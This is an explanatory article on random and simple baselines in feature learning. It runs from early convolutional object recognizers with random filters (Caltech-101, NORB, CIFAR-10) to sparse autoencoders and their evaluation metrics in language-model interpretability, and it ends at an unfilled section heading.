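# Random-network and simple baselines, from early feature learning to sparse autoencoders

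## Learned features, sparse codes and what a baseline tests

Feature learning is machine learning that automatically finds useful descriptions of data, which engineers once designed by hand. Researchers score a feature-learning method by, for example, the accuracy of a classifier that uses its features. A baseline is the score that something much simpler, or something that has learned nothing, gets on the same measurement. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the method's score is due to learning. Baselines have been particularly relevant to two lines of research. Around 2010, computer vision researchers learned features from photographs to recognize objects. Since 2023, researchers trying to understand language models have used sparse autoencoders, which rely on closely related mathematics, to break down what those models represent.

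### Features from unlabelled images

A computer represents a colour image 32 pixels on a side as a list of 3,072 numbers. The rule that connects such a list to the word "dog" is very complicated, and most learning algorithms cannot find it directly. Engineers therefore first computed intermediate numbers, called features, and trained the algorithm on those. A feature might measure how strongly an edge at a certain angle shows in one corner of the picture. Good features make the remaining problem easy enough for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label from the total.

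Designing good features for a new problem was slow and required expertise. *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, 2012) describes two alternatives. One was to train a large, flexible model, such as a deep neural network, on a large number of labelled examples, but most tasks did not have enough labels. The other was to learn the features from unlabelled images, which were easy to download in bulk, and use the few available labels to train a linear classifier on those features. The unlabelled images did not have to show the objects being classified, because random snippets of photographs might still contain the general structure of images, such as edges and textures.

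Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, set out the usual procedure. The researcher cuts small patches, say six pixels square, from random places in the unlabelled images and evens out their brightness and contrast. A learning algorithm uses these patches to learn a function that turns any patch into K numbers. The researcher slides this function across each labelled image, sums its outputs within each quarter of the image, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting 4K numbers. The classifier's accuracy on new images is the score for the learned features.

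But that accuracy depends on the patch size, K, how far the function moves at each step and the summing, as well as on what the algorithm learned. Coates complained that although benchmark results had generally improved as models grew more sophisticated, it was unclear which ideas were responsible.

### Sparse coding and its two parts

One of the leading algorithms for the learning step was sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field had introduced in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to natural images. It rebuilds each input as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a larger stock. The stock is the dictionary, a matrix D whose columns are the vectors, and the weights for input x⁽ⁱ⁾ form a list of coefficients s⁽ⁱ⁾. In the version that Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, used, training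 looks for the D and the coefficients that minimize

Σᵢ ( ‖Ds⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ Σⱼ |sⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾| ), with every column of D of length 1.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by λ. The length of the dictionary columns is fixed because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the columns longer and the coefficients smaller.

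A small example shows why the penalty produces sparse codes. Take the input (1, 1) and a dictionary that holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two vectors, each with coefficient 1, rebuild the input exactly at a penalty of 2λ. The diagonal vector alone, with coefficient 1.41, rebuilds it just as well at a penalty of 1.41λ, so the code with a single active coefficient has the lower total loss. Over many inputs, the penalty also favors dictionary vectors that match common patterns in the data, because they allow sparser codes. Training alternates between solving for the coefficients with D fixed and solving for D with the coefficients fixed.

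A trained sparse coding system has two separable parts: the dictionary D and the encoder, which is the rule that turns a new input into coefficients. The natural encoder for sparse coding solves the minimization again for every new input with D held fixed, which is slow. Coates and Ng pointed out that the dictionary and encoder don't have to be paired this way. A much faster encoder compares the input with each dictionary vector and keeps only the part of the match above a threshold α, that is, max(0, dⱼ·x − α), where dⱼ is the j-th column of D. The dictionary can also come from a different algorithm, or a researcher can skip training and fill it with random noise or patches drawn from the data. An experimenter can change one part while holding the other fixed to find out which of them a good score depends on.

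### Why language models brought sparse codes back

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Reading this list one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails to show what a language model represents. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

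A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Here "feature" means a direction in the space of activations that stands for some concept, which differs from its meaning in computer vision. A space of n dimensions can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can contain grows exponentially with n. A network could use these extra directions, with some interference between them.

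In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in very small networks. When they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, with each feature absent 90 per cent of the time, it arranged the five feature directions as a pentagon. If only one feature is present, with value 1, trigonometry gives readings of 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along each of the two far ones, although those four features are absent. A unit that subtracts a small offset and outputs zero for any negative result removes these false readings. But if two non-neighbouring features are present together, each reads 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The scheme works only if such coincidences are rare, so the hypothesis needs sparse features.

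Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results carried over to real networks. They also had no settled definition of a feature. They considered three and worked with one, a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, but they warned against committing to it too early. So nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model to check a method's output against.

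### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis holds, each activation vector is a sparse weighted sum of unknown directions, and finding the directions is the old dictionary problem. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the tool that most researchers took up for it. For an activation vector x it computes

z = f(Wx + b), and then the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + c.

The vector z is usually much longer than x, and each entry of z is a latent. One row of W and one entry of b determine when a latent is active, and the matching column of D is the vector the latent contributes to the reconstruction. The vector c is a constant offset. Researchers say "latent" rather than "feature" because the method has to establish whether latents are the model's features, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

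There are two main ways to make the coefficients sparse. In the original method, f sets negative values to zero, and training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|, the same two terms as in sparse coding. Training can then lower the penalty by making active coefficients smaller than they should be, which makes the reconstruction somewhat worse. In the TopK design, f keeps the k largest entries of Wx + b and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed.

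Bricken and colleagues applied the original recipe to a layer of 512 neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 vectors on 8 billion activation vectors. They had also tried classic dictionary-learning methods, but preferred the SAE for two reasons. It scales easily to very large datasets, and its encoder is weak, just a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, much like a layer of the language model. A more powerful encoder might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot access. The second argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later work repeated it without testing it empirically.

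### What the usual scores measure

Researchers have no list of true features to check SAEs against, so they judge them by indirect measurements. Three common ones are explained variance, the auto-interpretability score and sparse probing. Sparse probing is a restricted form of linear probing, which researchers also use on a network's activations without an SAE.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write it as one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If these averages are 20 and 100, explained variance is 0.8. An SAE that always returned the mean activation would score zero.

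The auto-interpretability score tests how well a short description of a latent predicts where it is active. A language model writes the description after reading passages on which the latent is active. A language model then uses only that description to predict where the latent is active in other text. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" would cover every case but produce many false positives. The description "stop after don't" would avoid false positives but miss the cases with "won't". In one version of the prediction task, called "detection", the model picks out the passages on which the latent is active. In another, called "fuzzing", it sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether the marks show where the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated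 Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report such results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a labelled concept. For example, a probe trained on activations from French and English sentences learns one weight per neuron and classifies a sentence as French when the weighted sum of its activations is high enough. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can read, but the network may not use it.

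Sparse probing limits the probe to a few units, often one. It can measure, for example, how well the value of a single latent separates French text from other text. Wes Gurnee and colleagues had earlier applied this method to neurons and found some that detect French. They also switched off such a neuron to test whether the network relied on it. Shi and colleagues report that this raised prediction error by 8 per cent in a network of 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one of 6.9 billion. So in the larger network, a neuron can detect French well but have very little effect on the output.

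### Three baselines

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the episode as a model for testing explanations of neural networks. Researchers would run the whole analysis on a system known to lack what they are looking for, and check whether the analysis finds it anyway. Such systems are easy to build in AI, but there are several kinds, and each tests something different.

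Much of the confusion arises because an SAE study has two learners. The language model learns from text, the SAE then learns from the language model, and either can be left random while the other is trained. The earlier vision work usually had only one learner, the feature-learning algorithm, so it was clear which weights were random.

In an untrained-model control, the researcher trains an SAE in the ordinary way, but on the activations of a network whose weights are random, and computes the usual scores. If a score matches that of the SAE from the real network, this would mean that the score does not depend on anything the network learned, so it cannot by itself be evidence of learned computation. It could come from regularities in the text or from the network's architecture. The SAE may still have found something in the real network, since two sets of latents can be equally easy to describe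 and differ completely in content. Heap and colleagues add that a random network still does something to its input, such as preserving sparse structure that was already there, and an SAE might describe that faithfully. What the control tests also depends on which weights are randomized. If the researcher keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the network's entrance, the control tests whether the finding was already present in them.

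The second learner, the SAE, can be left partly random instead. The researcher uses the real language model and fixes some of the SAE's weights at their random starting values, for example the whole dictionary D, while training the rest. If this SAE ties with a fully trained one, learning those weights added nothing that the score measures. As Shi and colleagues stress, the other matrix and the offsets are still trained, so this is not a comparison with an SAE that learned nothing. A tie is also not evidence against the language model, whose activations are unchanged. The result also depends on what "random" means, because a dictionary of randomly chosen patches contains a good deal of information about the data even without training, while a dictionary of random noise contains none.

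A baseline can go further and leave the entire SAE untrained. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations to check the metrics themselves. A metric that measures learned structure should be much lower for both the untrained SAE and the random activations.

A simple baseline involves no randomness and is a different method that takes less compute for the same task, such as a linear probe for detecting a concept. If it performs as well as the SAE, the task doesn't require an SAE, and a practitioner has little reason to train one for it. This result doesn't settle whether the SAE's latents correspond to real features of the network, because a method can find real features and still be an inefficient way to detect a concept such as French. A probe also needs labelled examples of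 a concept that someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without labels and may help find concepts that nobody listed. Beating a simple baseline means little if the baseline is weak. SAEBench, which presents a set of standard tests for SAEs, cautions that reading single entries of the raw activations is a weak baseline for auto-interpretability.

All three comparisons assume that the metric can detect a difference between the two sides, which is sometimes false. Shi and colleagues describe an audit in which David Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly on the SAEBench metrics with different random seeds. The spread was about 0.2 per cent of the average for probing scores and 23 per cent for the noisiest metric, on which quite different SAEs could easily appear to tie. Metrics with low noise can also miss differences. On artificial data with known features, Chanin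 found one-latent probing accuracies above 0.99 for SAEs whose dictionary vectors had average cosine similarities to the true directions ranging from 0.56 to 0.79.

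## Random filters in a two-stage object recognizer

In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?*, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at New York University (2009) measured how much an object recognizer depends on feature learning. They built the same recognizer several times, changing only how its filters got their weights. On a popular benchmark, random filters came within three percentage points of the best learned ones, as long as two simple operations followed the random filters.

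The benchmark was Caltech-101, a collection of web photographs in 101 categories, usually with 30 labelled training images per category. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, had performed poorly on it. In a July talk, *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun (2009) reported an accuracy of 29.0 per cent for such a network trained only on the labels. A system with hand-designed features reached 64.6 per cent. The usual explanation was that the network had too many weights to learn from so few images.

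### One image through a stage

The recognizers process an image in one or two stages. For Caltech-101, the input is a grayscale image that measures 143 pixels on a side after preprocessing has evened out its brightness and contrast.

First comes the filter bank. A filter is a 9-by-9 grid of weights. At each position, the system multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. It then applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by a gain. The output for filter j is

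yⱼ = gⱼ tanh( Σᵢ kᵢⱼ ∗ xᵢ ),

where the xᵢ are the inputs, kᵢⱼ holds the filter weights, ∗ stands for sliding the filter across the input, and gⱼ is the gain. The first stage has one input and 64 filters, so it produces 64 grids of 135 by 135 numbers, called feature maps.

Next, rectification replaces every number with its absolute value. A filter that gives 0.8 on a light-to-dark edge gives −0.8 on the reverse edge, and rectification makes both 0.8.

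Local contrast normalization then subtracts from each number a weighted average of the numbers in a 9-by-9 window around it, across all the maps. It divides the result by the standard deviation in the same window, or by the image's average standard deviation if that is larger. A filter's output is then high only where it exceeds the typical output of all the filters around that position.

Last, average pooling takes the mean of each map over 10-by-10 windows placed five pixels apart, which shrinks the map to 26 by 26. If an object moves by a pixel or two, the output barely changes. But averaging can cancel positive outputs against negative ones. On a striped shirt, a filter's outputs might run 0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8, with an average of 0, the same as on a blank wall. If the outputs are rectified first, the average is 0.8.

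In a two-stage system, the 64 maps go through the same operations again. Each of the second stage's 256 output maps combines 16 randomly chosen maps from the first stage, so the second stage needs 4,096 filters. After pooling, each output map is 4 by 4, which gives 4,096 features in total. A linear classifier uses these features to choose among 102 labels, the 101 categories and a background class.

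### Four ways to set the filters

Jarrett and colleagues compared four training protocols. In R, the filters keep their random starting values and only the classifier learns. In U, an unsupervised algorithm learns the filters from image patches, and the filters then stay fixed while the classifier learns from labels. R+ and U+ start with the filters from R and U, respectively, and then use labels to train the whole system, including the filters. A double letter, such as RR, stands for a two-stage system.

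The unsupervised algorithm was Predictive Sparse Decomposition (PSD), which Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, had introduced to make sparse coding fast enough for recognition. Besides the dictionary, PSD trains an encoder, F(x) = G tanh(Wx + b), to predict the sparse code in one step, where G is a diagonal matrix of gains. For a patch x, a dictionary D and coefficients s, the loss is

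‖x − Ds‖² + λ Σⱼ |sⱼ| + α ‖s − F(x)‖².

The first two terms are the sparse coding loss. The third penalizes the distance between the coefficients s and the encoder's prediction F(x). For each training patch, the algorithm starts s at F(x) and adjusts it to lower the loss, with everything else fixed. It then holds s fixed, takes one small step to improve D and the encoder, and rescales the columns of D to length 1.

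When the weight α is 0, the encoder has no influence on the dictionary, and PSD is close to ordinary sparse coding. As α grows without limit, s has to equal F(x), and PSD becomes a kind of sparse autoencoder. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1. They found that the autoencoder version worked well when the code was about as long as the input, but that a finite α gave better features when the code was much longer.

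After training, the researchers discard the dictionary and keep the encoder. The encoder has the same formula as the filter bank, so the rows of W can serve directly as filters. For a two-stage system, they run images through the finished first stage and train the second stage's filters on the output.

So when a U system classifies an image, it applies filters learned with a sparsity penalty but does not compute true sparse codes. R differs from U only in the values of those filters. Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011), in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, pointed out that this kind of comparison does not test whether sparsity itself is useful.

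### Caltech-101 with 30 images per category

The table gives the accuracy of the two-stage systems in per cent, averaged over five random choices of training images. Most error bars are within one point. Guessing would score about 1 per cent.

| Operations after the filters | RR | UU | R+R+ | U+U+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectification, normalization, average pooling | 62.9 | 63.7 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
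| Rectification, average pooling | 33.7 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| Normalization, max pooling | 37.6 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Normalization, average pooling | 19.6 | 23.1 | 31.0 | 34.0 |
| Average pooling only | 8.8 | 9.1 | 29.7 | 32.0 |

With all the operations in place, the four protocols scored within 2.6 points of each other. Unsupervised learning scored 0.8 points higher than fixed random filters, a difference within the error bars. Supervised training added 1.8 points whether the filters were random or learned without supervision.

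With one stage, random filters scored 53.3 per cent and PSD filters 52.2 per cent. Supervised training raised these scores to 54.8 and 54.2 per cent. Gabor filters, small striped patterns that engineers had long used to detect edges at chosen angles, scored 52.3 per cent. So in a single stage, neither unsupervised learning nor hand design beat fixed random filters. Supervised training improved on them by only 1.5 points, while a second random stage added 9.6. When the group followed the Gabor filters with a second stage of templates taken from the first stage's output, the system scored only 55.8 per cent, seven points below two random stages.

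LeCun puts it more bluntly in his slides: "Random filters work as well as anything!", provided that rectification and normalization are present. In the table, accuracy with average pooling only falls to 8.8 per cent for RR and 9.1 per cent for UU, so the PSD filters did about as badly as the random ones. Only systems whose filters were trained with the labels kept a moderate accuracy, 29.7 per cent for R+R+ and 32.0 for U+U+.

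The 29.7 per cent is close to the 29.0 per cent reported for the earlier convolutional network in LeCun's talk. Adding rectification and normalization, which have no weights to learn, raised the result under the same protocol to 64.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that too many weights were not the reason the earlier network failed, since the better network had just as many.

The shares of the accuracy gain attributed to the operations and to learning depend on the order in which they are added. When added to RR with average pooling only, the two operations raise accuracy by 54.1 points, and supervised training then adds 1.8. In the other order, supervised training adds 20.9 points and the operations then add 35.0. The operations around the filters account for most of the gain in both cases, but learning helps much more when they are missing.

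The middle rows of the table show the same for unsupervised learning. PSD filters beat random ones by 13 points without normalization, and by 18 points with max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each window instead of the mean) and no rectification. A researcher who tested only one of these designs would have concluded that sparse feature learning was very valuable. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet accordingly described unsupervised pretraining as crucial for systems that lack the new operations in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (2010).

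This also makes PSD's first result harder to interpret. In 2008, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported 53 per cent on Caltech-101 with one stage of 64 learned filters, which they compared with exact sparse coding but not with random filters. Random filters later scored 53.3 per cent, but in a system that normalized after the filters, whereas the 2008 system rectified and pooled without normalizing. In the 2009 experiments, a one-stage system of the 2008 design scored 43.3 per cent with PSD filters and 31.7 per cent with random ones. Learning may therefore well have helped in 2008, although adding normalization would have made it unnecessary.

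### Why the operations help

Jarrett and colleagues called rectification the most important factor. They suggested two reasons. The sign of a filter's output often doesn't matter for identifying an object, and without rectification, neighbouring positive and negative outputs cancel in average pooling, which leaves mostly noise. The max pooling results support the second reason. Max pooling avoids this cancellation, and among systems without rectification, those with max pooling did much better than those with average pooling.

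Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues give some evidence on normalization in a follow-up, *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, written in 2011 but not posted until 2016. They recorded a trained network's feature maps for a photograph, then started from a random image and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same maps. The resulting images looked much more like the originals when the network included normalization, which is surprising because normalization removes information about the overall strength of the signal. The network with normalization also recognized more objects, 64.1 per cent against 59 per cent without it. The reconstructions cover only four photographs, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it.

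To investigate why random weights work at all, Jarrett and colleagues searched for the input pattern that produced the highest output from a pooled unit. For both PSD and random filters, these patterns were gratings (parallel stripes at a particular angle), though the ones for random filters were fainter and noisier. A 9-by-9 grid of random weights is never perfectly symmetrical, and the slight asymmetry was enough to make the whole stage respond most strongly to one orientation. Later work derived this effect mathematically.

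The learned filters may also have been worse than they could have been. PSD was trained on isolated patches, so it learned the same edge at several positions, which is redundant in a convolutional network because the network applies every filter at every position. In *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition*, Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues (2010) trained on larger image regions instead and got much more varied filters, including corner and cross detectors. But the improvement over the 2009 system on Caltech-101 was less than a point, so redundancy can't be the main reason for the near-tie there.

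A stronger classifier could also have changed how random filters compared with learned ones. With a support vector machine that compares images through histograms at several scales, one stage of PSD filters reached 64.0 per cent, about the same as two stages with the simpler classifier. Jarrett and colleagues did not report results for random filters with this classifier.

### More labelled images

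Caltech-101 suits a system that learns little. Jarrett and colleagues noted that many of its objects have distinctive textures and appear in few poses. The training set also has only 3,060 images, while the second stage alone has about 330,000 filter weights.

They therefore ran a second experiment, using the NORB dataset. *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (LeCun, Huang and Bottou, 2004) introduced this dataset, which contains photographs of 50 toys in five categories, taken from many angles and under different lighting. The toys have uniform colours, so texture is of little help in recognizing them. The version used in 2009 has 24,300 training images of 25 toys and as many test images of the other 25. The group trained two-stage systems on 20 to 4,860 images per category. Since the dataset and the network stayed the same, any change in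 the gap between random and trained filters would come from the number of labels.

With the smallest training sets, RR and R+R+ had comparable errors. As the number of images grew, the error of R+R+ fell to 5.6 per cent, while that of RR remained high even with rectification and normalization. The benefit of these two operations also shrank. On the full training set, R+R+ without either had an error of 6.9 per cent, only 1.3 points higher, so training largely made up for their absence when there were enough labels.

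Filters trained on many labels beat random ones in this experiment, but it left out UU and U+U+, so it can't show whether sparse filters learned without labels would have done so too. The network was also much smaller than the one for Caltech-101, with 8 and 24 maps instead of 64 and 256, and a small random bank is less likely to contain a good variety of filters.

The result was similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with about 5,000 training images in each of ten categories. In the 2011 follow-up, a two-stage system with all the operations scored 47.5 per cent with fixed random filters and 70.5 per cent after supervised training. Part of this gap may come from a new encoder, whose additional weights were also random when the filters were random.

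Rigamonti and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10, compared random filters with filters learned without labels under a sparsity penalty, running both through the same one-stage system. The learned filters gave clearly better accuracy, even when the system applied them by plain convolution. Computing true sparse codes for each image at classification time helped further only under strong Gaussian noise, where it raised accuracy from 60.3 to at most 63.5 per cent. The near-tie between random and learned filters on Caltech-101 therefore does not carry over to every dataset, even when the filters are learned without labels.

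### Screening thousands of architectures

Around the same time, Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues at MIT and Harvard took a different approach to studying the importance of architecture. In *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation* (2009), they generated 7,500 three-layer models with random design choices, including filter sizes, thresholds, pooling and normalization. Each model learned its filters from unlabelled video, such as clips from the television series *Law & Order*, and was then tested on telling cars from planes. The computation took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles.

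Accuracy ranged from chance (50 per cent) to above 80 per cent, and about one model in 500 was much better than the rest. The best designs kept roughly the same accuracy when the researchers retrained them from new random starting weights or on other clips, which suggests that their success did not depend on one lucky set of filters. But all these filters had learned from video, so the study did not test random filters. It also did not identify which design choices made the best models accurate. Settings for thresholds, pooling and normalization were slightly over-represented among the choices that predicted accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

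In *Beyond Simple Features*, Pinto and Cox (2011) turned off learning to save time and fixed every filter at random values, citing their own experience and the 2009 results of Jarrett and colleagues. They screened 5,915 two-layer and 6,917 three-layer models on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They picked the best models on one part of the dataset and measured their accuracy on another part with different people, so the selection did not inflate the final scores.

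The best single model got 84.1 per cent of the pairs right. A simple baseline, a one-layer Gabor-filter model of the brain's first visual area, got 77.0 per cent. A weighted combination of the baseline and the ten best models reached 88.1 per cent, above the previous record of 86.8, so random filters could be part of a record-setting system as well as a control that came close to one.

Pinto and Cox's system still learned a great deal from labels. Its classifier was trained on labelled pairs, and choosing ten designs out of almost 13,000 by their accuracy also fitted the system to the task. A typical random design did far worse than the selected ones. The benchmark was also easier than it looked, since people could match more than 90 per cent of the pairs from the backgrounds alone, with the faces masked out. Pinto and Cox did not train the filters of their winning designs for comparison,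 so they did not establish whether learning would have improved them.

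## Why random convolutional filters can be useful

Jarrett and colleagues had found by numerical search that units with random filters respond most strongly to gratings. Saxe, Koh and colleagues proved in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) that this is true for almost any filter in a simplified version of such a unit. The near-tie on Caltech-101 had prompted them to ask why random filters did so well there, and how much training adds once a researcher has chosen the architecture, meaning everything about a network except its weight values.

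### Convolve, square, sum

The unit they analysed covers one square region x of an image, n pixels on a side. It slides a k-by-k filter f over the region, squares the output at every position and adds up the squares:

p(x) = Σᵢⱼ ( (f ∗ x)ᵢⱼ )².

This is a convolutional square-pooling unit. Squaring removes the signs, as rectification did in Jarrett and colleagues' recognizer. A network has many of these units, with different filters and positions, and a linear classifier uses their outputs.

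Ordinary convolution, which Saxe and colleagues call "valid", applies the filter only where it fits entirely inside the region. The main proof uses circular convolution instead, where the filter visits every position and wraps around to the opposite edge when it extends past an edge.

A row of four pixels is enough to show the effect. The filter (1, −1, 0, 0) subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The row wraps around, so the last pixel is the left neighbour of the first. All inputs in the table have length 1 (their squares add up to 1), so none can produce a larger response just by having larger numbers.

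| Input | After convolution | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 |
| (−1, 1, −1, 1)/2 | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 4 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | (0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | (0.71, −1.41, 0.71, 0) | 3 |

The finest stripes produce the highest response, and shifting them by a pixel doesn't change it. A wave of half the frequency produces a response of 2 wherever it starts, and a uniform input produces 0. So the untrained unit is selective for frequency but not for position.

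Surprisingly, the input in the last row scores lower than the stripes, even though it has exactly the shape of the filter. The unit adds up outputs from all positions, so a pattern that matches the filter fairly well everywhere scores higher than one that matches it perfectly in a single place. This is why a unit whose filter looks like noise doesn't respond most strongly to noise.

### The two theorems

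Theorem 2.1 extends the example to any filter in two dimensions. Pad the filter with zeros to n by n and use the Fourier transform to split it into waves. Unless its strongest component is the constant one, an input of length 1 that maximizes the circular unit's response is

x[m, s] = (√2/n) cos( 2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ ),

where m and s are the pixel's row and column, and v and h are the vertical and horizontal frequencies at which the filter has its largest amplitude. The phase φ, which sets where the stripes begin, can take any value.

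The proof starts from the fact that convolution with a fixed filter is linear, so a matrix C can represent it and the response is ‖Cx‖². The Fourier transform turns x into a list of coefficients zᵢ, one per frequency, without changing its length. Circular convolution then only multiplies each coefficient by a number that depends on the filter, which gives

‖Cx‖² = Σᵢ λᵢ |zᵢ|², with Σᵢ |zᵢ|² = 1.

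Here λᵢ is the squared amplitude of the padded filter at frequency i. The response is a weighted average of the λᵢ, so it can't exceed the largest of them. An input reaches that maximum when all its energy is at the corresponding frequency. Since pixels are real numbers, each frequency must be paired with its negative, and the pair adds up to a cosine. The response depends only on the magnitudes of the zᵢ, so the cosine can have any phase.

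In the four-pixel example, λ is 0 for the constant input, 2 for the slower wave and 4 for the finest stripes. The filter-shaped input's energy is split equally between the slower wave and the finest stripes, so its response is 3.

The condition about the constant component matters in practice. With the filter (1, 1, 0, 0), λ is largest for the constant input, and the unit mostly measures brightness. That may explain why Saxe and colleagues also found that accuracy was the same whether they drew the weights from a uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian distribution, as long as the distribution was centred on zero. If the weights were positive on average, many filters would measure brightness.

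Theorem 2.2 returns to ordinary convolution. For any filter without a dominant constant component, there is a sinusoid whose response satisfies

p(sinusoid) ≥ p(x) − 4k³‖f‖²/n

for every input x of length 1. Circular convolution differs from the ordinary kind only at the edges, at fewer than 2kn positions. A wave of length 1 spread over n² pixels has no value larger than √2/n, so each edge position adds at most 2k²‖f‖²/n² to the sum. Multiplying the two gives the bound, which shrinks as the region grows.

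For the networks in the paper, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. No input of length 1 can produce a response above k²‖f‖², so the theorem guarantees something only when n is more than four times k. The smallest filters the group tested were 4 pixels wide, and the largest pooling windows were 9 positions wide. If the filter moves one pixel at a time, such a unit covers a region 12 pixels wide, only three times the filter's width, and larger filters make the ratio worse. The evidence at realistic sizes is numerical. The group computed the best inputs for both kinds of convolution, using 6-by-6 random filters on 20-by-20 regions. Saxe and colleagues noted in a 2010 workshop version of the paper that the two differ dramatically only near the border.

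The theorems also identify the best input but not how much better it is than the others. The filter (1, −0.1, 0, 0) also responds most strongly to the finest stripes, but its response is 1.21 for them and 0.81 for a uniform input, so it is hardly selective. The proofs also assume that the filter's outputs are squared and summed. The recognizer of Jarrett and colleagues instead took absolute values, normalized and averaged, so the theorems help explain its gratings but don't strictly apply to them.

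### Why a network needs many random filters

A single unit sums a region's energy across frequencies, weighted by the filter's λᵢ, so two very different regions can give the same number. A network can better tell such regions apart because its random filters peak at different frequencies.

Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) suggest in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* that random filters work partly because of what they call spectral coverage, the range of frequencies that a set of filters reaches. In modern image networks, they separated two operations that convolution normally combines: filtering each channel (feature map) across space, and mixing the channels at each pixel. When they left the spatial filters random and trained only the mixing, accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet came close to that of the fully trained networks. Accuracy fell considerably when every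 channel used the same nine random filters, as one would expect if coverage matters. The remaining gap closed as they made the networks wider, which added more random filters.

However, these networks learned a great deal. A weighted sum of several filters' outputs equals the output of a single filter that is the same weighted sum of those filters, so trained weights can combine random filters into useful ones. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) compares trained filters with frozen random ones in standard networks. Freezing the filters lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points in networks that can recombine filter outputs in this way, and by at least 16 points in the others. The classifier in the square-pooling networks of 2011 could not build new filters this way, because those networks squared the filter outputs before applying any trained weights.

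### Removing convolution

To test whether their analysis was related to accuracy, Saxe and colleagues built non-convolutional networks, which were identical to the convolutional ones except that they used a different random filter at each position. The theorems assume the same filter at every position, so they don't apply to these networks.

The group used simplified versions of two datasets. NORB-mono contains only the left image of each stereo pair of toy photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and CIFAR-10-mono is CIFAR-10 in grayscale. They picked 11 architectures at random from the 24 combinations of four filter sizes, three pooling sizes and two strides (the number of pixels the filter moves at each step). For each architecture, they created ten convolutional and ten non-convolutional networks with random weights for NORB-mono, and five of each for CIFAR-10-mono, for a total of 330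 networks.

Removing convolution lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points on NORB-mono and 1.5 on CIFAR-10-mono, with error margins of 0.29 and 0.93. The theory predicts a drop, but this one is small compared with the gain from using random networks instead of raw pixels. On CIFAR-10-mono, a linear classifier on raw pixels got 28.2 per cent, while the best random network got 53.2. Even without convolution, the random networks did significantly better than raw pixels, and some did as well on CIFAR-10-mono as their convolutional counterparts.

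In the workshop version, Saxe and colleagues mention preliminary experiments that pointed to other causes, such as the small part of the image each filter covers and the nonlinear functions after the filters. They conclude that convolution is one of several helpful ingredients. So the theorems correctly explain what a random unit detects, but they account for only part of the accuracy.

### Trained networks against random ones

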